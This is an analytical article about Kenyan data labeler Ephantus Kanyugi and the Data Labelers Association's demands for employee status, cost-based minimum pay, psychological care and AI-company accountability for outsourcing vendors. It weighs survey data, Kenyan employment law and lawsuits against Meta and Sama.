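# Ephantus Kanyugi's demands for labor protections in AI supply chains

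## Who is Ephantus Kanyugi, and what is he asking for?

Ephantus Kanyugi is a Kenyan data labeler and the vice-president of the Data Labelers Association (DLA), a workers' group that launched in Nairobi in February 2025. Data labelers, also called data annotators, mark, sort or check images, text, sound or the answers of AI systems so that companies can train and test those systems. Kanyugi and the DLA want data labelers in Kenya to have employee status, pay that covers their living and work expenses, and psychological care when the material is disturbing. They also want AI companies to be accountable for the firms they outsource to, and Kenya to regulate data labeling.

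### The work and the chain behind it

In an October 2025 interview with the news agency AFP, carried by CTV News, Kanyugi described a task that helps train an AI system to write autopsy reports. Labelers zoom in on dead people's injuries in crime scene photographs and trace the outline of each injury. The system learns what wounds look like by training on thousands of these marked photographs. Most tasks are less grim. In CBS News' *Kenyan workers with AI jobs thought they had tickets to the future*, labelers draw boxes around cars and pedestrians so that self-driving vehicles will not hit them, or circle abnormalities on X-rays and CT scans. People also check trained systems, for instance by judging whether a chatbot's answer is relevant and accurate.

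The companies that build AI seldom employ these people directly. They buy the work from an outsourcing firm or a labeling platform. An outsourcing firm hires staff, often in an office, and assigns them to a client's project. Sama, an American firm that once employed more than 3,000 people in Kenya, did this for Meta and OpenAI. A labeling platform is a website where people register, pick up tasks from home and usually earn by the task. Remotasks, the platform Kanyugi worked on, belongs to Scale AI, an American company whose clients include OpenAI, Microsoft and the US Defense Department. An AI company's order for labeled pictures can go to Scale AI, be split into thousands of small tasks on Remotasks, and reach a worker's laptop in Nairobi. This is the AI supply chain, and the worker at the end of it often doesn't know who placed the order. "I want to know who I'm working for," Joan Kinyua,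 the DLA's president, told the AI Now Institute in a February 2026 interview.

Even a data worker's employer can be hard to identify. For *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025), researchers asked 81 data workers which companies they had worked for. Some ticked both an outsourcing firm and a social media company, because the outsourcing firm had employed them to do the social media company's work. Four ticked only Facebook or its owner Meta, and the researchers could not determine who had employed them.

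### From CloudFactory to an association

Kanyugi likes computers but studied economics because he thought finance offered better prospects. The fullest account of what he did next is Arets's mid-2025 interview in *Data Labelers Association speaks up for invisible workers*. Kanyugi graduated in 2016 but couldn't find a job in his field because he had no experience or connections in it. He sold clothes on the street and looked after animals until a friend mentioned vacancies at CloudFactory, an outsourcing firm that tested applicants' analytical thinking and computer skills but didn't require a diploma. He started there in 2018, according to The Gig Work Podcast's *Labelling the Future*, and labeled images and maps in four-hour shifts. He was a freelancer, paid only for the hours he worked, while CloudFactory's regular employees also got insurance, a pension and maternity leave.

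Kanyugi registered on Remotasks in 2020, and he guesses he was one of the first Kenyans to join. For a while he worked eight hours a day at CloudFactory and another eight on Remotasks, then left CloudFactory because Remotasks paid far better. Its rates later fell steeply, and in March 2024 Remotasks shut down in Kenya and locked its workers out.

By then he had already begun to organize. He told Arets that he had been too deep in the work to recognize it as exploitation until he met Berhan Taye, a Stanford researcher who was studying the harms of AI development and wanted to hear about labelers' conditions. At the end of 2023 he and nine other data workers formed a collective. All of the founders had trained new labelers and still had contact details for thousands of them, an unusual advantage for a labor organization in a trade where most colleagues never meet.

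The ten wanted a trade union. Arets reports only that this "proved difficult in Kenya", and the DLA is still not a registered union. *Data Work Under Big Tech Is A Form Of Modern Slavery* (Kalia, 2026), an interview with Kinyua and Michael Geoffrey Asia, the DLA's secretary, describes one obstacle. Labelers sign non-disclosure agreements that, Kinyua said, explicitly bar them from joining unions. That would explain why workers hesitate to sign up, but not what went wrong with the plan for a union, which I have to leave open.

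The founders spent 2024 talking to workers. Kinyua remembers that most Kenyans then took "gig work" to mean driving for a ride-hailing app. In August of that year, the founders attended a workshop in Nairobi with content moderators from Germany. (Content moderators review material posted online and remove what breaks a platform's rules.) Kinyua writes in *Organizing Across Borders* that the moderators, who came from Essen, had won breaks away from the screen and special glasses against eye strain, and that these practical gains impressed the Kenyans. The Kenyans concluded that they needed an organization with legal standing before they could ask for anything similar. Kinyua later told the AI Now Institute that the DLA started because of this German works council. Kanyugi's account begins earlier, with the researcher and the collective of ten. Both accounts could be true if the collective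 came first and the workshop persuaded it to formalize.

The DLA launched on 13 February 2025 with substantial outside help. Siasa Place, a Kenyan civic organization, had mentored the founders and brought them into meetings they could not have entered alone. The lawyer Mercy Mutemi had taught them about their rights. The DAIR Institute and the AI Now Institute, which both research AI, helped pay for the launch, as did Turkopticon, which organizes labelers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform. The Data Workers' Inquiry, a project in which data workers investigate their own workplaces, helped with planning and publicity. About four months later, Kanyugi told Arets that the founders had paid for everything out of their own pockets, presumably meaning the running costs.

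Kanyugi is the association's vice-president and manages its programs. He sometimes speaks in Kinyua's place, as he did at a November 2025 conference announced in MEA-INDL's *Building Ethical AI from the Ground Up* (2025).

### How many workers the DLA speaks for

The DLA signed up 339 members in its first week, Computer Weekly reported. It had about 800 by the middle of 2025, and AFP gave the same figure that October. By June 2026 it had 1,100, according to *Life After Meta* (2026), an article by WageIndicator, a foundation that collects data on pay. Outsiders cannot easily check these numbers because the DLA does not disclose its members. Kanyugi says most members keep their membership secret for fear of what the platforms might do.

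He also gave WageIndicator a much larger number, saying "we met and trained around 30,000 workers" in six months. That is more than 160 people a day, including weekends, and by Kinyua's account everyone in the association except its three officers still has a labeling job. Large online sessions could perhaps reach that many people, but WageIndicator does not explain how Kanyugi arrived at the figure or which six months he meant. If the figure is right, the DLA's membership amounts to fewer than one in 25 of the people it met.

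The DLA also looks small by other comparisons. When Meta ended its contract with Sama in 2026, more than 1,000 workers lost their jobs, nearly as many people as belong to the DLA. A survey that the DLA and WageIndicator ran around that time drew 57 complete responses, though some workers may well have been too afraid to take part. Nobody seems to have a reliable count of Kenya's labelers, and the DLA has been doing its own research to find out who they are.

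The officers are still useful witnesses, because between them they have worked for Sama, CloudFactory and Remotasks, and they stay in touch with people who still do such work. But they have no mandate from the workforce as a whole, and some labelers probably disagree with them. Kinyua told Kalia that many workers defend the tech companies because they are afraid the jobs will leave Kenya. She also said that Sama moves work to other countries when Kenyans start to mobilize, so the fear has some basis. A labeler who would rather have a bad contract than none has a reason to want the DLA to keep quiet.

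The association is small, but it has partly made up for this by working with others. The Standard (2026) reported that in June 2026 the association joined five other worker groups in calling for an international convention on platform work, with Asia speaking for the DLA. In October, it and a project in Edinburgh launched guidelines for researchers and journalists who deal with data workers, at an event listed in ISOC LIVE's *Confronting the politics of research and journalism on data work and AI* (2026). Dachwitz's *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte* (2026) reports that a new global network, Data Workers United, cites the DLA's founding as an inspiration. The praise comes from allies, since the organizations behind the network include DAIR, which helped pay for the DLA's launch, and the German group SUPERRR Lab, which co-organized the August 2024 workshop.

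### The five demands

On 15 November 2024, three months before the launch, Kanyugi argued the labelers' case at a town hall at Aga Khan University in Nairobi, where he appeared as programs manager of "Data Labelers Kenya". The audience included data workers, lawyers, engineers and people from outsourcing firms. A CloudFactory representative, Festus Kiragu, spoke on a later panel about the firm's counseling and peer support. No government representative came. Pulitzer Center's *Redefining AI Labor* (2024), the organizers' summary of the event, mostly paraphrases Kanyugi and quotes only his remark that the work "never gets boring".

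All five demands are older than the town hall, at least in outline. The August workshop had produced eight joint demands by Kenyan and German data workers, as re:publica's *Am I Not Human?* confirms, and members of the DLA took part in drafting them. The text appears in SUPERRR Lab's *Data workers demand safe and fair conditions*. It is a collective document, and no line of it can count as Kanyugi's own wording. With that in mind, the five demands and their first appearances are these:

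1. **Employee status.** Companies should stop treating labelers as independent contractors when they work like employees (misclassification), a complaint Kanyugi made at the town hall, in the organizers' paraphrase, and a demand already in the August text.
2. **Pay that covers living and working costs.** The August text asks for proper compensation and wants tech companies to pay for work expenses such as equipment and internet access. Kanyugi called for fair compensation at the town hall, again in paraphrase, and in June 2026 he endorsed in his own words the Living Tariff, WageIndicator's estimate of the minimum a self-employed worker must charge to cover both kinds of cost.
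3. **Psychological care.** The August text asks for round-the-clock access to independent clinicians, the DLA made mental health support one of its aims at the launch in February 2025, and Kanyugi told AFP that October that labelers of crime scene images had received none.
4. **Responsibility of AI companies for their vendors.** This too is in the August text, while Kanyugi's own clearest statement came in June 2026, when he spoke of holding companies "accountable for the system that favours them".
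5. **Kenyan rules for data work.** The August text asks for data work to be a recognized occupation with laws to back it, though it does not single out Kenya. At the town hall Kanyugi asked for legal recognition of data labeling as a profession, in the organizers' words, and in mid-2025 he told Arets that the DLA was starting with a voluntary code of conduct for employers because "policy change takes time".

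The fourth demand in the August text is that AI companies sign contracts directly with workers, which would cut out the vendors. This fits a little awkwardly with the DLA's statement at its launch that it would seek collective bargaining agreements with the vendors, which assumes that they stay. Either approach could improve a labeler's position, but they make different companies responsible for paying and protecting the worker.

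The right to organize accompanies all five demands. Kanyugi called for unionization at the town hall, and *AI Is African Intelligence* (Koebler, 2026) lists an end to harsh non-disclosure agreements among the things Asia and the DLA are fighting for. The officers differ somewhat in method. Kinyua told the AI Now Institute that "naming and shaming" companies such as Meta works where laws do not. Kanyugi, at least in his 2025 interview with Arets, sounded more inclined to negotiate. He wanted a code the association could take directly to employers, and he pointed out that CloudFactory was already willing to offer longer contracts, better pay and travel expenses.

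## Why do they want employee status and higher minimum pay?

At CloudFactory, Kanyugi worked alongside employees who had the benefits he now wants for every labeler. He told Arets that if he fell ill or took leave as a freelancer, he could only hope there would still be a place for him afterwards. The Pulitzer Center paraphrased him as arguing at the Nairobi town hall that misclassification denies workers healthcare and job security.

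Contractors normally decide how to do a job, negotiate the price and work for whichever clients they like. In return they pay their own costs and get no sick leave. The DLA complains that labelers bear the costs without having the freedom. It therefore wants employment contracts with fair pay, sick leave, breaks and freedom of association, and has pursued these terms through its code of conduct and accompanying model contract. Members also told Computer Weekly about dismissals without warning, which a notice period would prevent.

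### How companies control the work

Kanyugi had to keep his webcam on while he worked from home, and tracking software monitored his computer. Remotasks could refuse to pay for hours of work if he labeled a single image wrongly or took too long. Kinyua told Kalia that platforms in Kenya require accuracy of 98% or more. One platform closed her account for breaking guidelines she hadn't known about, and nobody answered her appeals.

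Outsourcing firms control workers in a more familiar way. Kinyua had been hiding in CloudFactory's office washroom in the evenings so that she could stay and do the same type of work for Remotasks. Few employers would tolerate the hiding, but she says CloudFactory's official reason for firing her was the competing work. A ban on working for a competitor is hard to reconcile with the idea that a worker is running an independent business.

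Scale AI, which owns Remotasks, faces similar accusations elsewhere. In a US lawsuit, Clarkson Law Firm alleges on a worker's behalf that the company tightly controls workers and requires unpaid training. The privacy group noyb filed five European complaints in October 2026 over the tracking of freelancers on Outlier, another Scale AI platform, according to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026). Scale AI says it discloses its practices and requires workers' consent.

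### The Kenyan test for employment

Kenya's *Employment Act* (2007) defines an employee as someone "employed for wages or a salary". This is little help when the dispute is over whether a payment is a wage, so judges have had to use other criteria. In *Omusamia v Upperhill Springs Restaurant* (2021), a restaurant argued that its cook had been a contractor. The court considered who controlled what he did and how, who owned the tools, who stood to profit or lose, and whether the work was an integral part of the business. The judge held that no single factor is decisive. The cook won, partly because the restaurant had no invoices or contract to show that he was a contractor.

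Workers paid by the task can also be employees. In *Krystalline Salt Limited v Kwekwe Mwakele & 67 others* (2017), the workers packed salt for two shillings a bale. The Court of Appeal treated this piece work as a form of employment and held that the packers were entitled to the minimum wage and 28 days' notice. But it refused to convert their jobs into regular ones, a change the law allows for long-serving casual workers, and struck out their award for leave. Labelers who won employee status on those terms might get much less than the DLA is asking for.

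The salt packers also worked in the company's factory, whereas people on Remotasks worked at home on their own laptops. They could log in when they liked and take tasks from other firms, and the platform didn't have to offer them work. These facts favor the platform's owner. In the workers' favor, the platform set the price, judged the quality and could shut anyone out, and its owner sold the data they labeled.

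The law firm DLA Piper Africa, which has no connection with the labelers' association, writes that Kenyan courts may treat workers as employees if a platform exerts significant control over them. In *Navigating the legal grey zone of platform work in Kenya*, the Kenyan advocate Kashindi doubts that platform work fits neatly into either employment or independent contracting.

The test is also somewhat circular, because a company that withholds benefits creates some evidence that it doesn't owe them. EY (2025) describes a tax case in which a Kenyan tribunal noted that consultants' contracts lacked the fixed hours, benefits and payslips that employment contracts usually include. On balance, labelers who work set shifts in an outsourcing firm's office seem to have a strong claim to be employees. The result is much harder to predict for people who pick up tasks at home.

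### Status and the right to organize

The Employment Act defines a trade union as an association of employees, and a collective agreement as one between a union and an employer. Contractors don't obviously qualify for either. This may be partly why the founders found it difficult to start a union, although Kanyugi did not say so to Arets.

Other obstacles are practical. Kinyua had known Asia for years before she first saw his face in 2024, and the DLA avoids recruiting online because an employer might be listening. Kinyua says that after she spoke up at Sama, her quality scores fell from 100% to 56% because, she believes, the company had begun hunting for mistakes. Short contracts make retaliation easier because a firm can let them run out. Kinyua's contracts at CloudFactory lasted a month, and she told Computer Weekly that others last only a few days.

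WageIndicator reported in June 2026 that CloudFactory now offers three- and six-month contracts on new projects, and presented this as a sign that the DLA's publicity is having an effect. By law, an employment contract of three months or more must be in writing and set out hours, pay and any terms on leave and sick pay, and a worker cannot sign away the Act's minimum terms. WageIndicator does not say whether the new contracts make labelers employees or raise their pay.

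Even workers with employee status can lack job security. Sama gave Kinyua a contract and medical cover, but Fairwork (2025), a research project that scores companies on working conditions, found gaps there in living wages, employment security and collective representation. *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues, 2026) reports that Sama's score fell from five out of ten in 2023 to three in Fairwork's follow-up.

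### Kanyugi's earnings

CloudFactory paid Kanyugi about 20,000 shillings (roughly $180) a month, just below the tax threshold. He spent about $80 of that on travel to work.

Remotasks paid $10 to $20 an hour when Kanyugi joined in 2020. Rates fell as more people signed up, and eventually he was working three hours for $2, or about 67 cents an hour. That is a drop of at least 93%, and he says the tasks had become more complicated. The figures are his recollections, and he doesn't say exactly when the rates fell.

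Scale AI told AFP that its hourly rates equal or exceed the minimum wage wherever it operates. This could be true even of the 67 cents an hour Kanyugi complains about. Fairwork (2023) put Kenya's monthly minimum wage in 2022 at 15,201 shillings, then $122, or about 63 cents an hour for a 45-hour week. Kanyugi's rate would slightly exceed the minimum if the platform accepted all his work and he had no costs.

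Kanyugi recalls a client who promised £10 for a set of photos or videos of smiling children, then paid nothing because one of them was "no good". He also told CBS News that Remotasks closes some workers' accounts "the day before payday" and gives a policy violation as the reason. Remotasks replied that it had paid for all work that followed its community guidelines. But Kanyugi's complaint is that the company used its rules as a reason not to pay, and workers had nobody outside the company to appeal to. In AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, a data worker in India similarly says that Outlier suspended their account for a policy breach while they were waiting for $20 to $30.

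### The Remotasks closure

Many Kenyan workers had problems with their pay before Remotasks closed. In *Impact of Remotasks' Closure on Kenyan Workers*, Okinyi (2024) collected the accounts of fellow Remotasks workers. In December 2023 AirTM, the service that handled their pay, told them it was investigating money earned on Remotasks. It then froze their accounts, citing claims that they had obtained the funds improperly, and returned the money to Remotasks. One man could no longer pay his rent and moved in with a friend. Another worker needed the money for a sick child's medical bills.

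In March 2024, Remotasks emailed its users that it was "discontinuing operations in your current location effective March 8". The email, which appears in The Standard's *Popular online gig site Remotasks ceases Kenyan operations*, gave no specific reason and promised payment for completed work. Some users learned of the closure only when they tried to log in.

The company's later explanations are hard to reconcile. Jon Gold, citing the news site Rest of World, reported that a spokesperson attributed the shutdowns, which also affected Nigeria and Pakistan, to "enhanced security protocols" and blamed an administrative error for the failure to tell workers. In October 2025, Scale AI told AFP that it had reduced its presence in Kenya, but that it had closed labelers' accounts for breaking internal rules. A company leaving a country can close workers' accounts without finding fault with any of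 them. Scale AI may have left because it suspected widespread fraud, but it has not said so.

Scale AI also says it paid for every completed task, while labelers say it left them without money they were owed. Both statements could be literally true if Remotasks sent the money to AirTM and AirTM later sent it back. Payment records would show whether that happened, and a court could order the companies to produce them. The DLA was considering legal action against Remotasks in October 2025, but no filing seems to have been reported since.

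### What the 2026 survey found

The best evidence of what labelers usually earn is the 2026 survey by WageIndicator and the DLA, which received 57 responses, because one man's pay history and a disputed closure aren't enough to establish what is typical. The average respondent was about 27, and most had a bachelor's degree.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Average earnings in the previous month, from the main platform or firm | 21,850 shillings | 26,107 shillings |
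| Earned at least the legal minimum for similar jobs | 94% | 72% |
| Reached the Living Tariff | None | About 20% |

Men earned around $200 on average. Women earned 16% less, but that figure isn't adjusted for hours, and some men had worked 229 paid hours that month. Women did better than men in the comparison with the minimum wage, which does adjust for hours. These figures don't establish Kinyua's claim that women earn much less than men for work of the same quality, though it may be true.

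Much of the work was unpaid. Women spent an average of 20 hours a month on unpaid tasks, and 28% of men reported unpaid training, administration or contact with potential clients. Six in ten respondents found their work mentally exhausting. The risk was higher among people aged 30 or over and those with very insecure jobs. Nine in ten respondents worried about their future.

### Why the demand is for a cost-based floor

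Most of the respondents already earn the equivalent of a legal minimum wage, although none covers data labeling, so extending one to it would do little to raise their pay. WageIndicator's *Living Wages in the Gig Economy* (2024) explains that a living wage is calculated for an employee who works normal hours and whose employer pays part of the social security contributions. For the self-employed, the Living Tariff adds the costs of the job, the full social security contributions and an allowance for time spent on other activities.

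Kanyugi calls the idea "ingenious" because it accounts for labelers' expenses, such as insurance, internet access and electricity. "But once you start adding costs, 200 dollars doesn't go very far," he told WageIndicator. The tariff is also a partial substitute for employee status. Self-employed workers need a higher rate to cover costs that an employer might otherwise pay, such as a computer, an internet connection and the employer's share of social security.

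Kanyugi mentioned a platform, which he did not name, that offered $0.30 for 1,000 tasks. To earn $200 a month at that rate, a labeler would have to finish about 667,000 tasks. A 45-hour week comes to 195 hours a month, or 702,000 seconds, so the labeler would need to complete nearly one task every second. At a more plausible five seconds per task, the pay would be about 22 cents an hour. The offer is an extreme case, since the survey respondents clearly earned far more, but without a pay floor nothing stops a platform from making it.

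The percentages from the 57 responses would fit a group of 25 men and 32 women, so "two in ten men" would be about five people. Even if the men were a random sample, the true share of men who reach the Living Tariff could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 39%. Most men would fall short even at 39%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the result.

The selection of respondents is a bigger problem. According to WageIndicator's *Pay survey for data workers in Kenya*, the project reached workers through the DLA's channels, and people with grievances are presumably more likely to follow the DLA. The survey also coincided with the layoffs at Sama, which probably made respondents more anxious. I think the survey is decent evidence that a labeler can earn the legal minimum and still be unable to cover costs, but weak evidence of how many Kenyan labelers are in that position.

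### Market rates, skills and surplus labor

Companies reply that pay should reflect local conditions. Sama told CBS News that it paid a fair wage for the region. At the town hall, Kanyugi compared Kenyan pay of as little as $2 an hour with $15 to $60 elsewhere, and CloudFactory's Festus Kiragu answered that market conditions differ. Kinyua partly agrees, telling Kalia that the economies are different but the gap should not be so large.

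Kiragu's answer is a good reply to a demand for American wages, but a weaker one to the Living Tariff, which is based on Kenyan costs. A better version of the objection is that labelers may be no worse off than other gig workers. Fairwork's 2022 study of nine Kenyan platforms, mostly in transport and delivery, found insufficient evidence that workers on any of them earned the minimum wage after costs. Low pay would then be a wider Kenyan problem, but that would hardly justify ignoring it in data labeling.

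Kiragu proposed training Kenyans in new skills so that they could earn more and advance. Outlier has indeed advertised $30 to $50 an hour for experts in fields such as biology and coding, and the DLA offers training too. But most of the survey respondents already have degrees, and Kanyugi's rates fell while his tasks got harder. Edwin Mwaura, a labeler with eight years' experience, told WageIndicator that ordinary companies don't value what he has learned. Training can help people move into better-paid specialties, but it won't do much for those who still draw boxes around cars.

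The hardest objection to answer comes from Kanyugi's own account of the market. He told Computer Weekly that employers have little reason to pay more because, when frustrated workers leave, "they already have someone in the pipeline". The surplus of workers has probably grown since. In April, AP's *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1,000 workers* (2026) reported the mass layoffs, and Perrigo's *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (2026) reported that the company was liquidating by November.

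Individual workers can't bargain for better pay because there is a surplus of workers, which is the usual argument for a legal minimum. The surplus also means that a minimum could leave some people without work if clients respond by buying less or going elsewhere. How many jobs Kenya would lose depends on how sensitive those clients are to price, and neither the companies nor the DLA has published evidence on that. Written contracts, notice and prompt payment for finished work would probably cost clients less than a Living Tariff, so they seem less likely to drive work away. Setting minimum pay in Kenya alone is risky, and Kinyua wants labelers in India, Pakistan and the Philippines to organize as well.

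## Should AI companies answer for pay and psychological harm at their vendors?

Labelers of crime scene photographs spend the whole day "looking at dead bodies" without mental health support, Kanyugi told AFP in an interview carried by CTV News. The article names neither the vendor nor the AI company behind the project, so neither has had to respond. Kanyugi also said that labelers develop anxiety and depression from working as much as 20 hours a day. Removing disturbing images from the job would not prevent the harm caused by those hours.

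Asia, the DLA's secretary, told Koebler that he labeled pornography frame by frame for eight hours a day, then worked a second job in which he posed as an AI companion and exchanged sexual messages with strangers. He developed insomnia and post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and had trouble having sex with his wife. Because he held both jobs during the same period, the effects of the labeling can't be separated from those of the chats based on his account.

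### What the studies measured

*Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* has the best numbers on Kenyan data workers. Its questionnaire went out through the African Content Moderators Union. Of the 63 people who answered a question about problems at work, 54 selected high emotional stress and 47 selected a lack of psychological support. The researchers call the study exploratory, and several of them are officers of the union. Most respondents (67 of 81) were out of work, and the reports of emotional stress are not diagnoses. The study is decent evidence that distress is common among the former workers the union could reach, but how common it is across the industry remains unknown.

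It is also mostly a study of content moderators. Of the 81 respondents, 78 had moderated content, 18 of them while also labeling data, and only three had worked solely as labelers. The results can't be assumed to apply to people who only label data, for example by drawing boxes around cars. WageIndicator's survey with the DLA did include labelers, but the six in ten who called their work mentally exhausting were reporting something much milder than trauma.

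Job titles can mislead, though. Naftali Wambalo told CBS News that he trained AI at Sama to recognize pornography, hate speech and extreme violence, which meant looking at people being slaughtered and children being abused. This is technically labeling, but it exposed him to the same kind of material that moderators see. The content a worker handles probably predicts harm better than the job title does, but nobody seems to have surveyed Kenyan labelers according to the content they handle.

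The clinical evidence also comes mainly from moderators. Shopifreaks' *Sama, a Nairobi-based AI outsourcing firm* (2026) mentions a 2024 lawsuit that alleged severe PTSD, depression and anxiety among 140 former Sama moderators. Nathan Nkunzimana, another former Sama worker, told CBS News that a psychiatric evaluation had found him and his colleagues "thoroughly sick". Diagnoses are stronger evidence than questionnaire answers, but people who are suing aren't a random sample of the workforce, and the companies have yet to contest the diagnoses at trial.

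### The care workers want and the care companies describe

In the joint demands of August 2024 that SUPERRR Lab published, workers ask for round-the-clock access to independent clinicians. They also want companies to assess how much extreme content each person can tolerate, before and during the job, and to keep support available after someone leaves. Contracts should state what the content will be, without a catch-all such as "any other duties". The last demand addresses cases like that of Fasica Berhane Gebrekidan, who told CBS News that she thought Sama had hired her to translate, but ended up reviewing images of dismembered bodies.

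The Data Labelers Association (DLA) tries to provide some care itself. In 2025 it told Arets that it wanted to offer free workshops and guidance, and its website now lists counseling among its services. The website gives no figures, and an association this small could hardly treat a large share of the workforce.

Companies say they already provide care. Sama told CBS News that "fully-licensed professionals" counseled its staff, but workers called the counseling woefully inadequate. In April 2026, Annepeace Alwala, who ran Sama's Kenyan operation, said the company provided medical cover and on-site counseling by licensed practitioners (TechTrends KE, *Over 1,000 Jobs at Risk as Sama Announces Nairobi Office Redundancies*). CloudFactory says it offers counseling and peer support. Scale AI told AFP that it warns people about sensitive topics, lets them stop a task at any time and offers an anonymous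 hotline.

The complaints could be justified even if all of this is true. A licensed counselor may have too little time, or may work for the firm that decides whether to renew a worker's contract, which is presumably why the joint demands include independent clinicians. A labeler paid by the task is free to stop, but probably loses income by doing so.

### The argument for holding the client responsible

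Spelled out, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. The AI company decides what workers look at, how soon it needs the data and what it will pay.
2. The vendor employs the workers or contracts with them.
3. The vendor can't offer better pay or care than the client's price and deadline allow.
4. So duties that bind only the vendor miss the company that controls the conditions, and the AI company should share them.

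The first premise is strongest when applied to disturbing content. The client commissions the task, so it can know in advance that the material includes autopsies or child abuse, warn the vendor, and pay for clinicians. The premise is weaker when applied to deadlines. Former Sama workers told CBS News that Sama pushed them to finish faster than the client required, and that finishing early could leave them without work or pay for the rest of a project. Sama denies this. If the workers are right, some of the pressure came from the vendor.

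The third premise has a bigger problem, which comes from a figure that OpenAI's critics like to cite. CBS News saw documents in which OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour per worker, while the workers received about $2 before tax, or 16% of the price. Sama replied that this was a fair wage for the region. The other $10.50 was not all profit, since Sama also had to pay for things like offices and supervisors, but it is hard to believe that Sama could not have paid workers $3. On these numbers, OpenAI's price did not keep wages at $2, and a higher price might have changed nothing for the workers.

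The argument holds if the third premise becomes a claim about what the client could do. A client that pays by the worker-hour can write a minimum wage into the contract and ask to see the payroll. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* cites earlier research in which conditions at outsourcing firms improved when clients demanded better ones. This is a good case for holding clients responsible for both pay and care, though vendors still bear much of the responsibility.

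### Promises that workers cannot check

AI companies already accept some responsibility in principle. Anthropic told AFP in October 2025 that it requires its subcontractors to pay labelers at least $16 an hour and to follow rules on wellbeing when the content is sensitive. OpenAI said it has strict rules on safety, fair pay and workers' rights, and acts when a subcontractor breaks them.

GlobalLogic, a subcontractor on Google's Gemini models, dismissed almost 250 people in the United States after several complained about pay and conditions. A Google spokesman said that GlobalLogic, "as the employer", was responsible for those conditions, although Google also says it audits its subcontractors and holds them to a code of conduct. Meta and Microsoft declined to discuss their relationships with Scale AI.

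Anthropic's promise is the easiest to test because it includes a number. At $16 an hour, a labeler would earn in twelve and a half hours the $200 or so that men in the WageIndicator survey averaged in a month. Almost none of them can have been paid that rate. This doesn't show that a vendor broke Anthropic's rule, since the respondents may have worked for other clients. WageIndicator does mention that Edwin Mwaura, the labeler with eight years' experience, has prompted the models behind ChatGPT and Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, but it doesn't say who hired him or what the work paid.

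Mwaura's position would be typical. A worker who suspects a breach first has to find out who the client is, which vendors often conceal. The rule is normally part of a contract between the AI company and the vendor, which the worker hasn't signed and usually can't read, let alone sue over. OpenAI can act against a vendor only if somebody reports the breach, and a worker bound by a non-disclosure agreement may be afraid to. The firings at GlobalLogic probably added to that fear. If AI companies published their supplier rules and named their vendors, workers could at least tell whether a promise applied to them. They would also need a way to complain to the client without going through their employer.

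Audits are the usual substitute, and Fairwork's (2025) assessment of Sama shows what an audit can and can't find out. Sama agreed to take part but did not give the researchers access to its sites or approve a company-wide survey, so they interviewed 32 workers they found through unions, other contacts and social media. Fairwork awards a point only when it has enough evidence, so a company can meet a standard and still not get the point. Sama's score fell to three out of ten partly because the researchers could not confirm that it had kept seven of its 24 promises from 2023.

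One of the three points was for safe working conditions. Workers had said that compulsory wellness sessions could fall outside paid hours, and Sama changed its policy to pay for them. It also extended its illness and injury policy to mental health problems caused by work. But Sama stopped doing content moderation in March 2023, before Fairwork first assessed it, so the point doesn't cover the conditions that moderators are suing over.

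The audit did not give Sama the point for a living wage. Sama's new monthly minimum in Kenya was 30,805 shillings ($238), and the company left dependents out when it calculated the cost of food. Six months later, Alwala was still telling the press that staff had "living wages". The audit gave outsiders reason to doubt this claim, but it couldn't make Sama pay more.

Fairwork now offers a certificate to client companies that write its standards into their supplier contracts, with a follow-up audit after a year or two. This would deal with the access problem if the contract required the vendor to let auditors in. But the scheme is voluntary, and clients that want to hide poor conditions at their vendors have little reason to join.

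### The code of conduct and model contract

The DLA's answer is its code of conduct and model contract. MEA-INDL credits Kinyua with an important role in developing both. Kanyugi told Arets that the association was working on the code with the labor ministry, the IT ministry and a Kenyan human rights organization, among others. AFP reported in October 2025 that the DLA planned to unveil the code that month.

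Neither text seems to be publicly available, so a clause-by-clause account is impossible. There is also no sign of a launch or that any company has signed. Besides the employment terms the DLA campaigns for, Arets mentions maternity leave, and AFP mentions psychological support for people exposed to harmful content.

These are all duties of an employer. Neither account mentions the price the AI company pays or the deadlines it sets, the disclosure of clients' names, or who would pay for the counseling. Unless the full text goes further, a vendor could sign the code and its clients would owe the workers nothing. The documents might still be useful if an AI company required its vendors to use the model contract. A vendor that denied someone sick leave would then also be breaking its agreement with a customer it needs.

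### The cases against Meta and Sama

Workers have made more progress in Kenya's courts in holding the client responsible. Daniel Motaung, a South African who moderated Facebook content at Sama, sued Sama and Meta in May 2022, alleging human trafficking, irregular pay, poor mental health support and union busting. Meta argued that a Kenyan court had no jurisdiction over it because it is incorporated in the United States and Ireland. According to Nothias's *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*, the judge kept Meta in the case in February 2023, partly because the company earns advertising revenue in Kenya.

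By then Meta had decided to close its moderation hub at Sama, and more than 200 people lost their jobs. In March 2023, 183 moderators sued. They alleged unfair dismissal and said Meta had told its next contractor, Majorel, not to hire them. In a preliminary ruling, a judge held that Meta was the moderators' "true employer", in part because they reviewed content in Facebook's software. That June the court ordered Sama to keep paying the moderators and Meta to provide them with medical, psychiatric and psychological care.

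This was very close to what the DLA wants from AI companies, but the moderators had trouble enforcing it. Mediation failed later that year, and the moderators' lawyer, Mutemi, accused the other side of buying time. In December 2023 the court refused to hold Meta in contempt. In September 2024 the Court of Appeal allowed both cases to continue.

No trial judgment seems to have followed. In November 2026, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (Ngugi, 2026) still described the dispute as a test of whether Meta can step back from the moderators' welfare. Four and a half years after Motaung sued, the workers have established that a Kenyan court can hear their claims against Meta, but not that Meta owes them anything. A Remotasks labeler would have even more to prove, starting with the fact that someone employed them.

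More moderators have since gone to court. Muthoni reports in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* that thirty of them are claiming 3.6 billion shillings over trauma and exploitation. That is 120 million shillings each, or about $930,000. HapaKenya (2026) gives a larger figure of $1.6 billion for the lawsuits, but this seems to belong to a different case, in which two Ethiopians and a Kenyan rights group accuse Meta of amplifying hate speech during the Tigray war.

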